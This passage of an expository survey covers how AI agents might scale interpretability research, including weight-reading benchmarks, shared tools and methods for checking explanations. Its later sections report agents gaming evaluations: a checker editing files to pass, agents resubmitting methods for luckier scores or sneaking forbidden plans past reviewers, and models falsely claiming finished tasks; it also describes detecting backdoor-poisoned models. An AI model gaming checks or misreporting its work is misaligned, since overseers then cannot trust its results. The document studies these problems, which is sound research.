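The researchers then trained networks on new games. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes. For an earlier network that used only six of them, it found exactly those six. But it wrongly inferred that the player catches a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand still and hit it. An auditor would care more about what the network does than where the holes are.

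Goworek and colleagues also tested Astra on small language models of 190 million weights, some of which they had poisoned so that a certain keyword made them write gibberish. Astra had to pick the poisoned model from a pair by reading the weights, without running any code. It was right ten times out of ten when the poison had been present throughout training, and seven out of ten when it had been added at the end. Random guessing would get seven or more right about 17% of the time. Astra never found the keyword or worked out what it did. At best, this kind of reading could help an organiser decide which of two models to investigate first.

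Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Claude was good at small calculations. It correctly inferred from one network's weights that training had stopped after about three steps. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known image dataset, it found the pattern in the last layer that separates vehicles from animals.

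Claude was much worse at interpreting the patterns than at finding them. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude still found the group of vehicles but named its members as if they were in the usual order. It misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted. It mistook a network that classified satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy for an animal classifier, and labeled the output for trees "frog".

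Ahmed concludes that Claude combined "local arithmetic" with its knowledge of well-known datasets. He ran most of the tests only once and didn't test Astra. Working through 125,000 numbers without a calculator may also be too much for any reader.

His results also show, however, that pooling several readings by vote would sometimes give a unanimous wrong answer. Claude read three different networks trained on pictures of fast food and wrongly named CIFAR-10 each time. Similarly, Astra gave the same wrong name, Frogger, in all three of its readings of another game that Goworek and colleagues had invented.

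Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, provide the broadest test so far, with 42 tasks on networks ranging from 2,000 weights to 7 billion. The agents can analyse the weights with code, but the benchmark forbids or strictly limits running the network. The score for a task is

$$S = S^{+}\, e^{-2.23D}\,(1-0.1u)\left(1-0.1\,\frac{E}{E_{\text{budget}}}\right)$$

Here $S^{+}$ is success at the task, from 0 to 1, and $D$ is damage to the network's other abilities. The last two factors slightly penalize changing many weights ($u$) and using up the allowed test runs ($E$). A repair that lowers performance elsewhere by 10% loses a fifth of its score.

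| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repairing a network | 0.404 | 0.571 (9 of 13 tasks) |
| Recognising an impossible repair | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Writing a network from nothing | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

Claude averaged 0.535 over the five types on all 42 tasks. On the 38 tasks that both models attempted, Claude averaged 0.546 and GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.568. These are lower bounds, because runs suspected of breaking the rules score zero until someone reviews them. The high scores are mostly for small networks. Marasini and colleagues report that no agent's repair of a language model came close to one found by ordinary training methods. Claude's score of 0.492 for recognising impossible repairs is about what guessing would give.

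Agents work better on language models they can run. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), an agent gets 16 examples of a task and up to 50 runs of the model, and its weight edits can match ordinary fine-tuning. But an agent can add a skill to a model without explaining how the model's existing skills work.

None of this comes close to reading a large model from its weights. If a weight takes four tokens to write out and an agent can hold a million tokens at once, each agent could read 250,000 weights. Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion, so reading them all would take about 128,000 agents. Nearly all of these agents would get a fragment from the middle of the model, far from the inputs and outputs, where Astra and Claude found most of their clues.

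Large groups of agents will probably still have to run experiments. According to Ahmed's summary of the MIT work, Astra couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, but it could once it had access to their attention patterns. Goworek and colleagues suggest using agents for the large amount of repetitive inspection in interpretability research, which doesn't require a superhuman ability to read weights.

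## Sharing tools, models and findings

Large groups of people or agents can use each other's results only if they study the same model and can find what others have done. They also need somewhere to run the model. Researchers have built shared tools for each of these needs, and in 2026 Anthropic tested several agents that shared their findings as they worked.

### A common model

A note about one neuron is little help to someone who studies a different model. For years, researchers coordinated informally by using GPT-2. Google's Gemma models now have a similar role, partly because Google DeepMind has published dictionaries of features for them, Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3. Neuronpedia hosts both. Gemma Scope 2 includes *transcoders* as well as SAEs. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its features describe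 a step of the computation.

A published dictionary saves other groups a lot of preparation. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that saving the activity of every layer of a small Llama model on a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes. A group that downloads a dictionary needs none of this storage, and its notes refer to the same features as those of other groups using that dictionary.

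The drawback is that researchers concentrate on small models. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined 184 papers on the insides of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% covered only models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. In 2024, the typical newly released open model was 10.3 times as large as the typical model in the research papers, up from 2.7 times in 2019 and 2020. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe this gap as growing, but it has not grown steadily, since the ratio ranged from 4.8 to 67.7 in the years between.

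### One running model for many users

A model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory on graphics cards, which means many cards in several machines. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service with funding from the US National Science Foundation, keeps large models loaded so that researchers elsewhere can experiment on them. Researchers write their experiments with a free programming library called NNsight. An experiment goes through these steps:

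1. The researcher writes Python code that says which activity to read or change. In one example, the code sets three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 while the model processes "The truth is the".
2. NNsight records the operations without running them, and sends the record to NDIF.
3. NDIF runs the model and carries out each operation when the computation reaches the right layer.
4. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher asked to save. Here, the model's next word is "lie".

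NDIF saves time by sending little data back to the researcher. Petals, an older system that spreads a model over its users' machines, has to send the model's internal activations to the researcher's computer, which changes them and sends them back. Petals was about as fast as NDIF at ordinary predictions, but this extra transfer made it much slower at activation patching.

NDIF users can share one copy of a model because they cannot alter its weights and can run only operations from an approved list. They can still simulate a change to the weights during their own runs. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets researchers run any code, so each researcher needs a separate copy of the model.

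Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured the cost in seconds rather than money. These are their averages for Llama 3.1 70B, where the experiment is activation patching on 32 sentences from the Mary and John task:

| | Researcher's own cluster | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model ready | 43.6 s | 0.7 s |
| Running the experiment | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

A single experiment takes about 3 seconds on NDIF and 46 on the researcher's own cluster, which has to load the model first. The cluster loads it only once and then runs each experiment slightly faster than NDIF, so the total times would be equal after about 114 experiments. NDIF is mainly useful to people who don't have a cluster.

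In the tested version, users took turns. As the number of simulated users of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1 to 100, the typical wait grew roughly linearly and became less predictable. This suits people, who spend most of their time thinking between experiments, but agents would queue more. If each experiment occupied the model for a third of a second and 100 agents submitted at the same moment, the last would wait about 33 seconds. An organiser with a thousand busy agents would need several copies of the model, but far fewer than a thousand.

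### A public record of labels and graphs

Neuronpedia began hosting attribution graphs in June 2025 (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). Visitors can generate a graph for their own prompt or upload one made elsewhere. By August, they had made more than 7,000 graphs and could also intervene on the features in them (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). This makes a shared graph much more useful than a picture in a paper, because anyone can open it and test the explanation that accompanies it.

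However, nobody is responsible for reconciling what visitors add. Each graph covers one prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues list merging graphs from several prompts as an open problem. The 7,000 graphs are therefore closer to raw notes than to an account of a model. Volunteers have started to build tools that would help, and Neuronpedia lists one for comparing features side by side and another for repeating the experiments in published papers.

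### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Circuit-finding software is hard to compare when each team tests its own on different behaviours. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) provides a benchmark with four tasks and five models.

One part of the benchmark tests how well a method finds the components that matter for a task. A team either submits circuits of several sizes or scores every component so that the organisers can build the circuits themselves. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, explains that the organisers measure faithfulness at each size and take the area under the resulting curve. This prevents a team from reporting only the size that makes its method look best. The choice of size can matter a lot, as it did for the Mary and John circuit.

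In the other part, teams try to find where a model holds a particular variable, such as the position of a repeated name. Each team names a place in the model and supplies a way of separating the activity there into meaningful components. The organisers then change the component that supposedly holds the variable and check whether the model's behaviour changes as it should.

Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features did no better than plain neurons at locating a given variable in a model's activity, which supports the case for neurons as units. Distributed alignment search did best. It learns which part of the activity holds the variable from examples where the correct result is known. Someone has to name the variable first, so the method is good for testing a worker's guess but can't supply one.

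In the competition, teams did particularly well at finding circuits when they combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable effects. This is encouraging for having several researchers or agents attempt the same problem, at least where a program can combine their scores. The benchmark doesn't cover the harder step of explaining what each component does, and a method that performs best on four tasks may do worse on a fifth.

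### Two communities and one word

Researchers don't agree on what "mechanistic" means. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses of the word. The strictest covers only research that identifies causes inside the network. The other three cover any study of a model's internals, work by a particular community, and all interpretability research.

The confusion comes from the field's history. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while working on image models, to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that highlight important pixels. His group turned to language models in 2021. Language researchers had been studying the internals of these models since about 2016, but the two communities had little contact, and Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the newer community often reinvents the older one's methods and rediscovers its findings.

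One example is *probing*, in which researchers train a small classifier to read information from a model's activity. By 2019, language researchers had found that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model. Researchers later found a very similar problem with SAEs, whose features can score well even when they come from a random transformer. A team that knew the older work would have had good reason to include a random model as a control from the start. But many popular guides for newcomers list only work from 2021 or 2022 onward.

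A large project could avoid much confusion by recording the type of evidence for each finding, so that others know whether a worker only observed when a neuron is active or also tested its effect.

### Five organisations try the same method

Attribution graphs are the best example so far of several organisations working on one method. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed the method on an 18-layer model, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used *cross-layer transcoders*, in which a feature at one layer can help predict the MLP output of every later layer.

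Members of Anthropic's fellowship programme then released a free version for small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. EleutherAI wrote its own version independently, and Goodfire built another to study how GPT-2 compares numbers. Researchers from these groups and from Google DeepMind and Decode wrote *The Circuits Research Landscape* together.

Many of the original findings held up. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the smallest Gemma 2 model first activated features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin". It also had shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. Most graphs made sense overall, though they had missing pieces and parts nobody could interpret. In many other cases, the transcoder failed to reproduce so much of the activity that researchers couldn't trace the circuit. Arora and colleagues later repeated one of Anthropic's case studies with neurons in place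 of transcoder features and got similar results, so at least that finding doesn't depend on the choice of unit.

Circuit tracing gave different results from earlier work in two cases. In one, GPT-2 has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Goodfire found that the model uses a collection of rules of thumb. One feature is active only when the year ends in a number near 11, and it promotes larger numbers, while other features promote large numbers whatever the year. Another feature promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. An earlier study without transcoders had given a somewhat different account. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* calls the result a successful replication, but says that it hints at differences in how such tools break up a computation.

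The other disagreement is about addition. Researchers who studied many sums together found evidence that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them with a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task show something more like a lookup table, with features for particular combinations of numbers. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders split the helix into separate features, because training rewards them for preserving the information in the model's activity but not its geometry. Each graph also covers only one sum, such as 57 + 39, so it doesn't show how the model adds in general.

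Writing one report together made these conflicts easy to see. It also gave the researchers a place to publish failures. For instance, they reported that one extra round of training made a transcoder better at imitating GPT-2's predictions but slightly worse for making graphs. Other groups can now learn this before they try the same training.

### A fruit fly's brain as a comparison

The closest thing to a completed project of this kind is the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which the FlyWire consortium published in 2024. It includes 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Software first traced the neurons through electron microscope images. It made many mistakes, such as joining two neurons or cutting one in half, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting them. Assuming 1,800 working hours in a year, that is about 26 minutes per neuron.

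All the proofreaders edited a single shared version, so each correction was immediately available to the others, and the system recorded who had made it. Contributors could label any neuron, including one that others had already labeled. The consortium also sorted the neurons into more than 8,000 cell types, which gave separate laboratories a common set of names.

Much of this approach would also work for studying a language model. Software can do a quick first pass over all the units, as it did for the fly, and people or agents can correct the results in one shared record. At 26 minutes per neuron, this work would take about 74 person-years for GPT-2 XL.

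But the proofreaders' questions were easier to answer, because they could usually look at the image again to decide whether two pieces belonged to the same cell. There is no such image for checking the claim that a neuron detects V shapes. The fly also has many neurons of the same type, so a description of one often applies to others.

More importantly, the FlyWire consortium spent years mapping the wiring of a fly brain, whereas interpretability researchers start with a complete and exact wiring diagram. A language model's weights provide it, and anyone can download them if the model is open. Interpretability researchers want to explain what the wiring does, and fly researchers are still working on that with their finished map. FlyWire is good evidence that hundreds of people can build one accurate record together, but much weaker evidence that they could divide up the job of understanding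 it.

### Agents with a shared forum

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a research group of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace, but they posted findings to a common forum and shared their code. Their task was to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The task's score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than the weaker one, and 1 if it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

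Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of adjusting earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. This isn't an interpretability problem, but some of the agents' methods used the strong model's internal activity. An organiser could set up a group to study circuits in the same way.

The agents made much more progress when each started with a different research direction, even a vague one. Without different directions, they soon converged on a few ideas, such as training the strong model on its own answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that they still scored almost three times as high as the people.

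Researchers who choose problems independently are likely to duplicate some of each other's work. If 50 people each chose one of Nanda's 200 open problems at random, they would cover about 44 of them. If they all chose at random from the same 20 attractive problems, they would cover only 18 or 19. Copies of one language model presumably find the same problems attractive, so a group of them would be closer to the second case.

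*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether a forum helped groups of five agents train bad behaviours out of small models. On sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, a group with the forum closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 17.1% for a group without it.

This is weak evidence for sharing, because Chen and colleagues ran each version once. In a separate comparison on the same behaviour, the complete setup closed 29.4% of the gap. The two comparisons may have differed in other ways, but if they didn't, chance alone can make as large a difference as removing the forum did.

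The forum didn't stop the agents from converging. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one published method. Giving five agents different directions written by human researchers didn't improve the results, though it had in the April experiment, possibly because the literature already contained a good method for these problems and little was lost when all the agents used it.

Interpretability seems closer to the April case, since nobody knows the best way to explain a large model. The agents also usually have no score from which they could tell that they had settled on a bad idea. Assigning different directions takes little effort, so an organiser might as well do it.

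How the agents read each other's findings may also matter. In early trials, Wen and colleagues compared two kinds of search with copying all the findings into every agent's workspace. Copying worked best, because the agents could come across useful results they wouldn't have thought to search for. If this holds more generally, agents would get more from a full download of a record like Neuronpedia than from its search box.

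Sharing everything is a problem when the aim is to compare independent attempts, because agents that have read each other's explanations are no longer independent. An organiser could share code, data and failed experiments immediately, but keep explanations private until each agent has committed to one. Chen and colleagues did something similar. Their agents had to describe a method in a short paper before training, and couldn't change the description once the results were in.

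### Credit and closed models

Wen and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish only what worked, whereas agents record every dead end by default. A researcher who spends a month showing that an approach fails, or correcting other people's labels, has little to show an employer. FlyWire partly addresses this by recording who made each edit, and a project on language models could easily do the same. It should probably also count failed replications as contributions, since otherwise people will prefer to add new labels even though many existing ones remain unchecked.

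None of these tools gives researchers access to the internals of a closed model, whose owner keeps the weights secret. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that NDIF can't do this for models such as GPT-4 and Claude. They argue that a company could run the same kind of service on its own machines without releasing the weights. But the company would have reason to refuse, because they acknowledge that people could use access to a model's internals to find and exploit its weaknesses.

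What outsiders learn from open models may not apply to closed ones, and for now they have no way to check. Lindsey and colleagues say that the mechanisms found in small open models are often less exciting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which only Anthropic can examine. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best training methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise, though they tested only one method and suspect that they applied it badly. They could run this test only because they had access to Anthropic's own model and training system, which a volunteer with a good result on Gemma doesn't have.

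## Checking the explanations that many workers produce

By the earlier estimate, labelling every pole of Qwen3-32B would cost about $20,000. If a person needed ten minutes to decide whether each label is right, checking all 3,276,800 would take about 300 person-years. Most labels would therefore go into the shared record without a person checking them.

Checking only a sample is much faster. Checking 400 randomly chosen labels would take about 67 hours and give the share of bad labels to within five percentage points. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, researchers read the explanations for the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 SAE and judged that 38% of them failed. Some were too broad or too narrow, some described the input when the feature was about the model's output, and some were false. An organiser can learn from a sample roughly how many labels are bad, but not which of the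 unchecked labels are bad.

Automatic scores are supposed to fill that gap. But labels that human experts wrote with all of Neuronpedia's tools scored lower than those from both the fixed pipeline and an agent. The experts' labels may have been worse, but so many of the pipeline's explanations failed a careful reading that the score probably also rewards something other than what a reader needs. *DECODE* (2026) calls the usual arrangement a "self-referential validation loop" because language models both write and grade the explanations, with no correct answer to compare them with.

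Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that human reviewers who face a large volume of AI-generated research may feel pressure to hurry. They also expect the remaining mistakes to be hard to see. Developers train models partly on human approval, which discourages only the mistakes that people notice.

### Comparing an agent with published research

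One way to check an agent is to give it a problem that people have already solved. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) did this with six published circuits. Two were versions of the Mary and John circuit in different models, and the largest consisted of 64 heads in a Llama model that track which object is in which box.

Their agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, studied each component separately. It received 20 example prompts and could look at attention patterns, patch activations, or use the *logit lens*, which converts a component's output directly into probabilities for the next word. In each round it reviewed the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and designed experiments to choose between them. It often wrote its own test sentences. For one head in the Mary and John circuit, it replaced the people with a company and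 its client to see whether the head still worked.

Once every component had an explanation, Claude grouped the components by function without running any more experiments. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in all, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component.

GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the descriptions in the original paper. The agent came fairly close to the experts, but Claude did about as well when it saw a fixed set of experimental results once and couldn't ask for more. The extra experiments brought no consistent gain on this test.

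Haklay and colleagues see the agent's ability to test and revise its ideas as a real advantage, but the test may be too coarse to show it. GPT-5 had at most seven descriptions to choose from, and only two for one circuit, so a vague explanation could easily match the right one. The scoring also ignores how the agent reached its answer, so an agent that tests and revises its ideas well gets the same mark as one that guesses the same answer.

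The published answers weren't entirely reliable either. Researchers had described one head in a small Pythia model as a previous token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. An agent that correctly reported this would lose a mark. The label may be more accurate for the sentences the original researchers used, but someone who found it in a shared record wouldn't know of that restriction.

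Claude also had one of the answers in advance. When asked directly, it could list the heads in the Mary and John circuit and their roles without running any experiment. This wasn't obvious from its ordinary work, in which it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the paper's terms, and still made mistakes. For the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, it could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

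To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results on the Mary and John circuit with shuffled versions of the same results:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

Claude's accuracy dropped sharply when the noise level $\alpha$ rose above 0.7, so it was relying at least partly on the experiments. Below that level, the noise made little difference. The real pattern may still have been visible, or Claude may have filled in the gaps from memory. The circuits that Khan and colleagues used for HyVE reduce the risk of recall, because no published paper describes the roles of their components.

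### A test without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues propose a way to check groups of heads that doesn't need any expert's description. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's behaviour. One part of a head's weights (KQ) determines which tokens it attends to, and another (OV) determines what it writes to the residual stream. The researchers swap each part separately and measure how far the model's predictions move:

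$$d(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical. A good grouping puts each head close to the others in its own group and far from those in other groups. A head's *silhouette score* is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the others in its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. If $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.4, the score is 0.75. A negative score means the head would fit better in another group.

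These are the average scores for the five circuits on which they tried it:

| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | Single-pass groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

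Random groupings scored lowest on every circuit, so the test can distinguish them from the others. Results varied a lot from run to run, so the test could also help in choosing among repeated attempts. The agent's best grouping for the acronym circuit scored 0.30, well above the experts' 0.16. On four of the circuits, higher-scoring groupings tended to agree more with the published ones, but on the Pythia circuit score and agreement were almost unrelated.

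However, the test doesn't check the descriptions, so Claude would get the same score if it grouped the heads correctly but explained all of them wrongly. Two heads that barely affect the output would also appear similar, even if they had different functions. The number of swaps grows quickly with the number of heads, since 64 heads already make 2,016 pairs. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, and it covers only attention heads.

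### Running the code

A reviewer can at least check whether the experiments behind an explanation gave the reported results. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent called MechEvalAgent to do this. One part checks whether the plan, code and report are consistent with each other. Another reruns the experiments without seeing the report, and a separate agent compares the two sets of results. MechEvalAgent also tests whether the finding holds for new data or another model.

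Bai and colleagues tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. Agents had written 20 of them, half as replications of published work and half as answers to open questions, and people had written the other ten. More than 90% had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80% failed some check of whether the claims, plans and code agreed. Many of the problems were mundane, such as missing packages, but others undermined the conclusions:

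- An agent studying the Mary and John circuit wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit had a performance score of −4.2%.
- Removing a supposedly important circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.
- An agent calculated a correlation of 0.66 from the first 20 examples without saying so. The full dataset gave 0.72, which is a better result than the one it reported, and the human reviewer hadn't noticed the difference.

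People found 87 failures in the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 that the people had missed. The comparison favours the agent, because Bai and colleagues counted a failure if any of the agent's three runs reported it, while only one person reviewed each project. Still, people took an average of 2.2 hours per project, while the agent usually took less than half an hour to check work by other agents.

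These numbers also give a rough estimate of how many failures everyone missed. If all 138 reported failures are real, and the agent and the people miss failures independently, the overlap between their lists implies a total of about 153 (87 × 118 / 67). That leaves about 15 that neither found, or more if both tend to miss the same ones.

Reading the report is a poor substitute for running the code. When Bai and colleagues stopped the agent from running code, or showed it only the report, its agreement with the human reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45% on average. But running the code can't prove that an explanation is right, because a genuine result may fit several explanations, as with HyVE's weaker tests.

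The checker also needs monitoring. In early trials, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although it was instructed not to. It also changed some code it was supposed to copy exactly. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and monitored the changes. The speaker in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that automation won't advance the field unless researchers also automate some of the evaluation, but says they don't yet have the tools to evaluate the evaluators.

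Nobody seems to have measured how often interpretability agents deliberately cheat. The nearest figure comes from the agents that shared a forum while they trained bad behaviours out of small models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, flagged 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it used training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight, it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer. Some runs fell into more than one of these categories.

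The research was on training methods, so the rate may be quite different for interpretability. The most common trick would work there too, since an agent could rescore a label until it got a favourable sample of passages. If agents cheated on 2.4% of labels, a full set for Qwen3-32B would include about 79,000 obtained by cheating. The real rate could also be higher than the measured one. Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and confirmed the flagged cases, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

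Agents seem to cheat more when they can't succeed honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. An agent asked to explain a neuron that has no simple explanation is in a similar position. An organiser should therefore accept "no explanation found" as an answer and give it as much credit as an explanation.

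### When several explanations fit

An organiser who gives the same question to several workers and keeps the answers they agree on may still need to check those answers, because a network's behaviour may fit more than one explanation.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible circuit inside it. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit could be interpreted in terms of simple logical steps in 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations, most of them incompatible with each other.

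A network can compute the XOR of two inputs, A and B, in different ways. It can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it can check for "A without B" and "B without A", and answer 1 if either is true. The answers are always the same but the intermediate steps differ, so two workers could disagree about how the network works and both predict its output perfectly.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that matched them. Both algorithms passed the kind of intervention test that the MIB benchmark uses for locating variables, with 159 perfect matches in all.

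The problem got worse in larger networks. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations they found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the same network on several tasks at once lowered the number, but only up to about four tasks. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so the toy result may exaggerate the problem for them. Méloux and colleagues accept that the result might not carry over to language models, but think anyone who believes it doesn't should show why.

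*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) presents a proof that several circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to the same task. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of every subset of certain groups of neurons in real language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high, which is a good reason to start with behaviours that the model performs confidently. Setting neurons to zero also led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their activity with samples from other inputs.

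However, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits with different parts can be functionally interchangeable, so two workers who list different attention heads may have found the same mechanism. It would be better to compare what their explanations predict about new inputs than to compare the lists.

Méloux and colleagues also consider a more relaxed view, in which an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. On this view, having several good explanations may be harmless. Having several is more of a problem if people want to know what the model will do in untested situations, because explanations that agree on every test so far could disagree there.

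### When workers share their mistakes

Workers can also agree because they tend to make the same mistake. Suppose a language model gives the same wrong explanation of a head 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. A majority of nine copies will choose the wrong explanation 73% of the time, and a majority of 99 copies will choose it about 98% of the time. Adding copies therefore makes the group less accurate even as it becomes more confident. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) describes wrong agreement among repeated answers from open-weight models as essentially mechanical, with little need for a more complicated cause.

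Mixing models helps less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of these questions. For two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, the figure was 99.87%. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that models acting as judges were about as correlated with models from other companies as with models from their own. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another when every judge's vote was counted as independent, but not when the test allowed for shared errors. These findings weaken the case for using another company's model as a critic, although GPT-5 did catch a mistake by Claude at Goodfire.

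*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more optimistic about agreement among independently trained models, provided that their errors differ. Before relying on such agreement, an organiser can give several models the same circuits with known answers and measure how often two of them propose the same wrong explanation.

Shared assumptions can have the same effect as shared weights. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is safe, but all depend on the same theory of how such models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten fail. In an interpretability project, many explanations could easily depend on a single SAE dictionary in the same way.

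One proposal is for an agent to periodically produce a few new results that capture what a large body of research has found. Researchers would score these results by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them alone. People would then have less to review, and there would be fewer hidden connections that they could miss.

### How false explanations build up

Suppose that agents propose 1,000 explanations, of which 100 are true, and that a test accepts 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. It accepts 80 true explanations and 45 false ones (5% of 900), so 36% of the accepted explanations are wrong.

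The organiser then repeats the test on those 125 explanations. What this achieves depends almost entirely on whether the false ones pass again for the same reason:

| | True accepted | False accepted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| Independent repeat | 64 | about 2 | about 3% |
| Repeat in which half the false ones pass again for a shared reason | 64 | about 24 | 27% |
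| Repeat with the same errors | 80 | 45 | 36% |

The independent repeat wrongly removes 16 true explanations, but it also removes nearly all the false ones. If the original and the repeat share even half of their errors, most of this benefit disappears.

Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, applied the same kind of reasoning to laboratory science. He concluded that researchers who treat the usual 5% threshold as proof of a discovery will be wrong at least 30% of the time, and recommended a threshold of 0.1%. In the example, if a test that strict still caught 80 of the true explanations, it would accept only about one false one. Stricter thresholds are fairly practical when computers run the tests, but they guard only against false explanations that pass by chance. If two properties always occur together in the test passages,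 more passages of the same kind won't distinguish them. Causal scrubbing had the same weakness.

The share of accepted explanations that are wrong also depends on how many explanations were true to begin with. *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’* (Loiselle and Ramchandra, 2015) called Colquhoun's figure of 10% "wholly unrealistic". If half of the 1,000 explanations were true, the test would accept 400 true and 25 false ones, so 6% of those accepted would be wrong. If 1% were true, 86% of those accepted would be wrong.

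For interpretability, the right figure probably varies with the type of claim. A label like "the word 'of'" is much more likely to be true than a full account of a 26-head circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It warns that SAEs, probes and even methods that intervene on the network can produce plausible explanations of random networks. It recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives.

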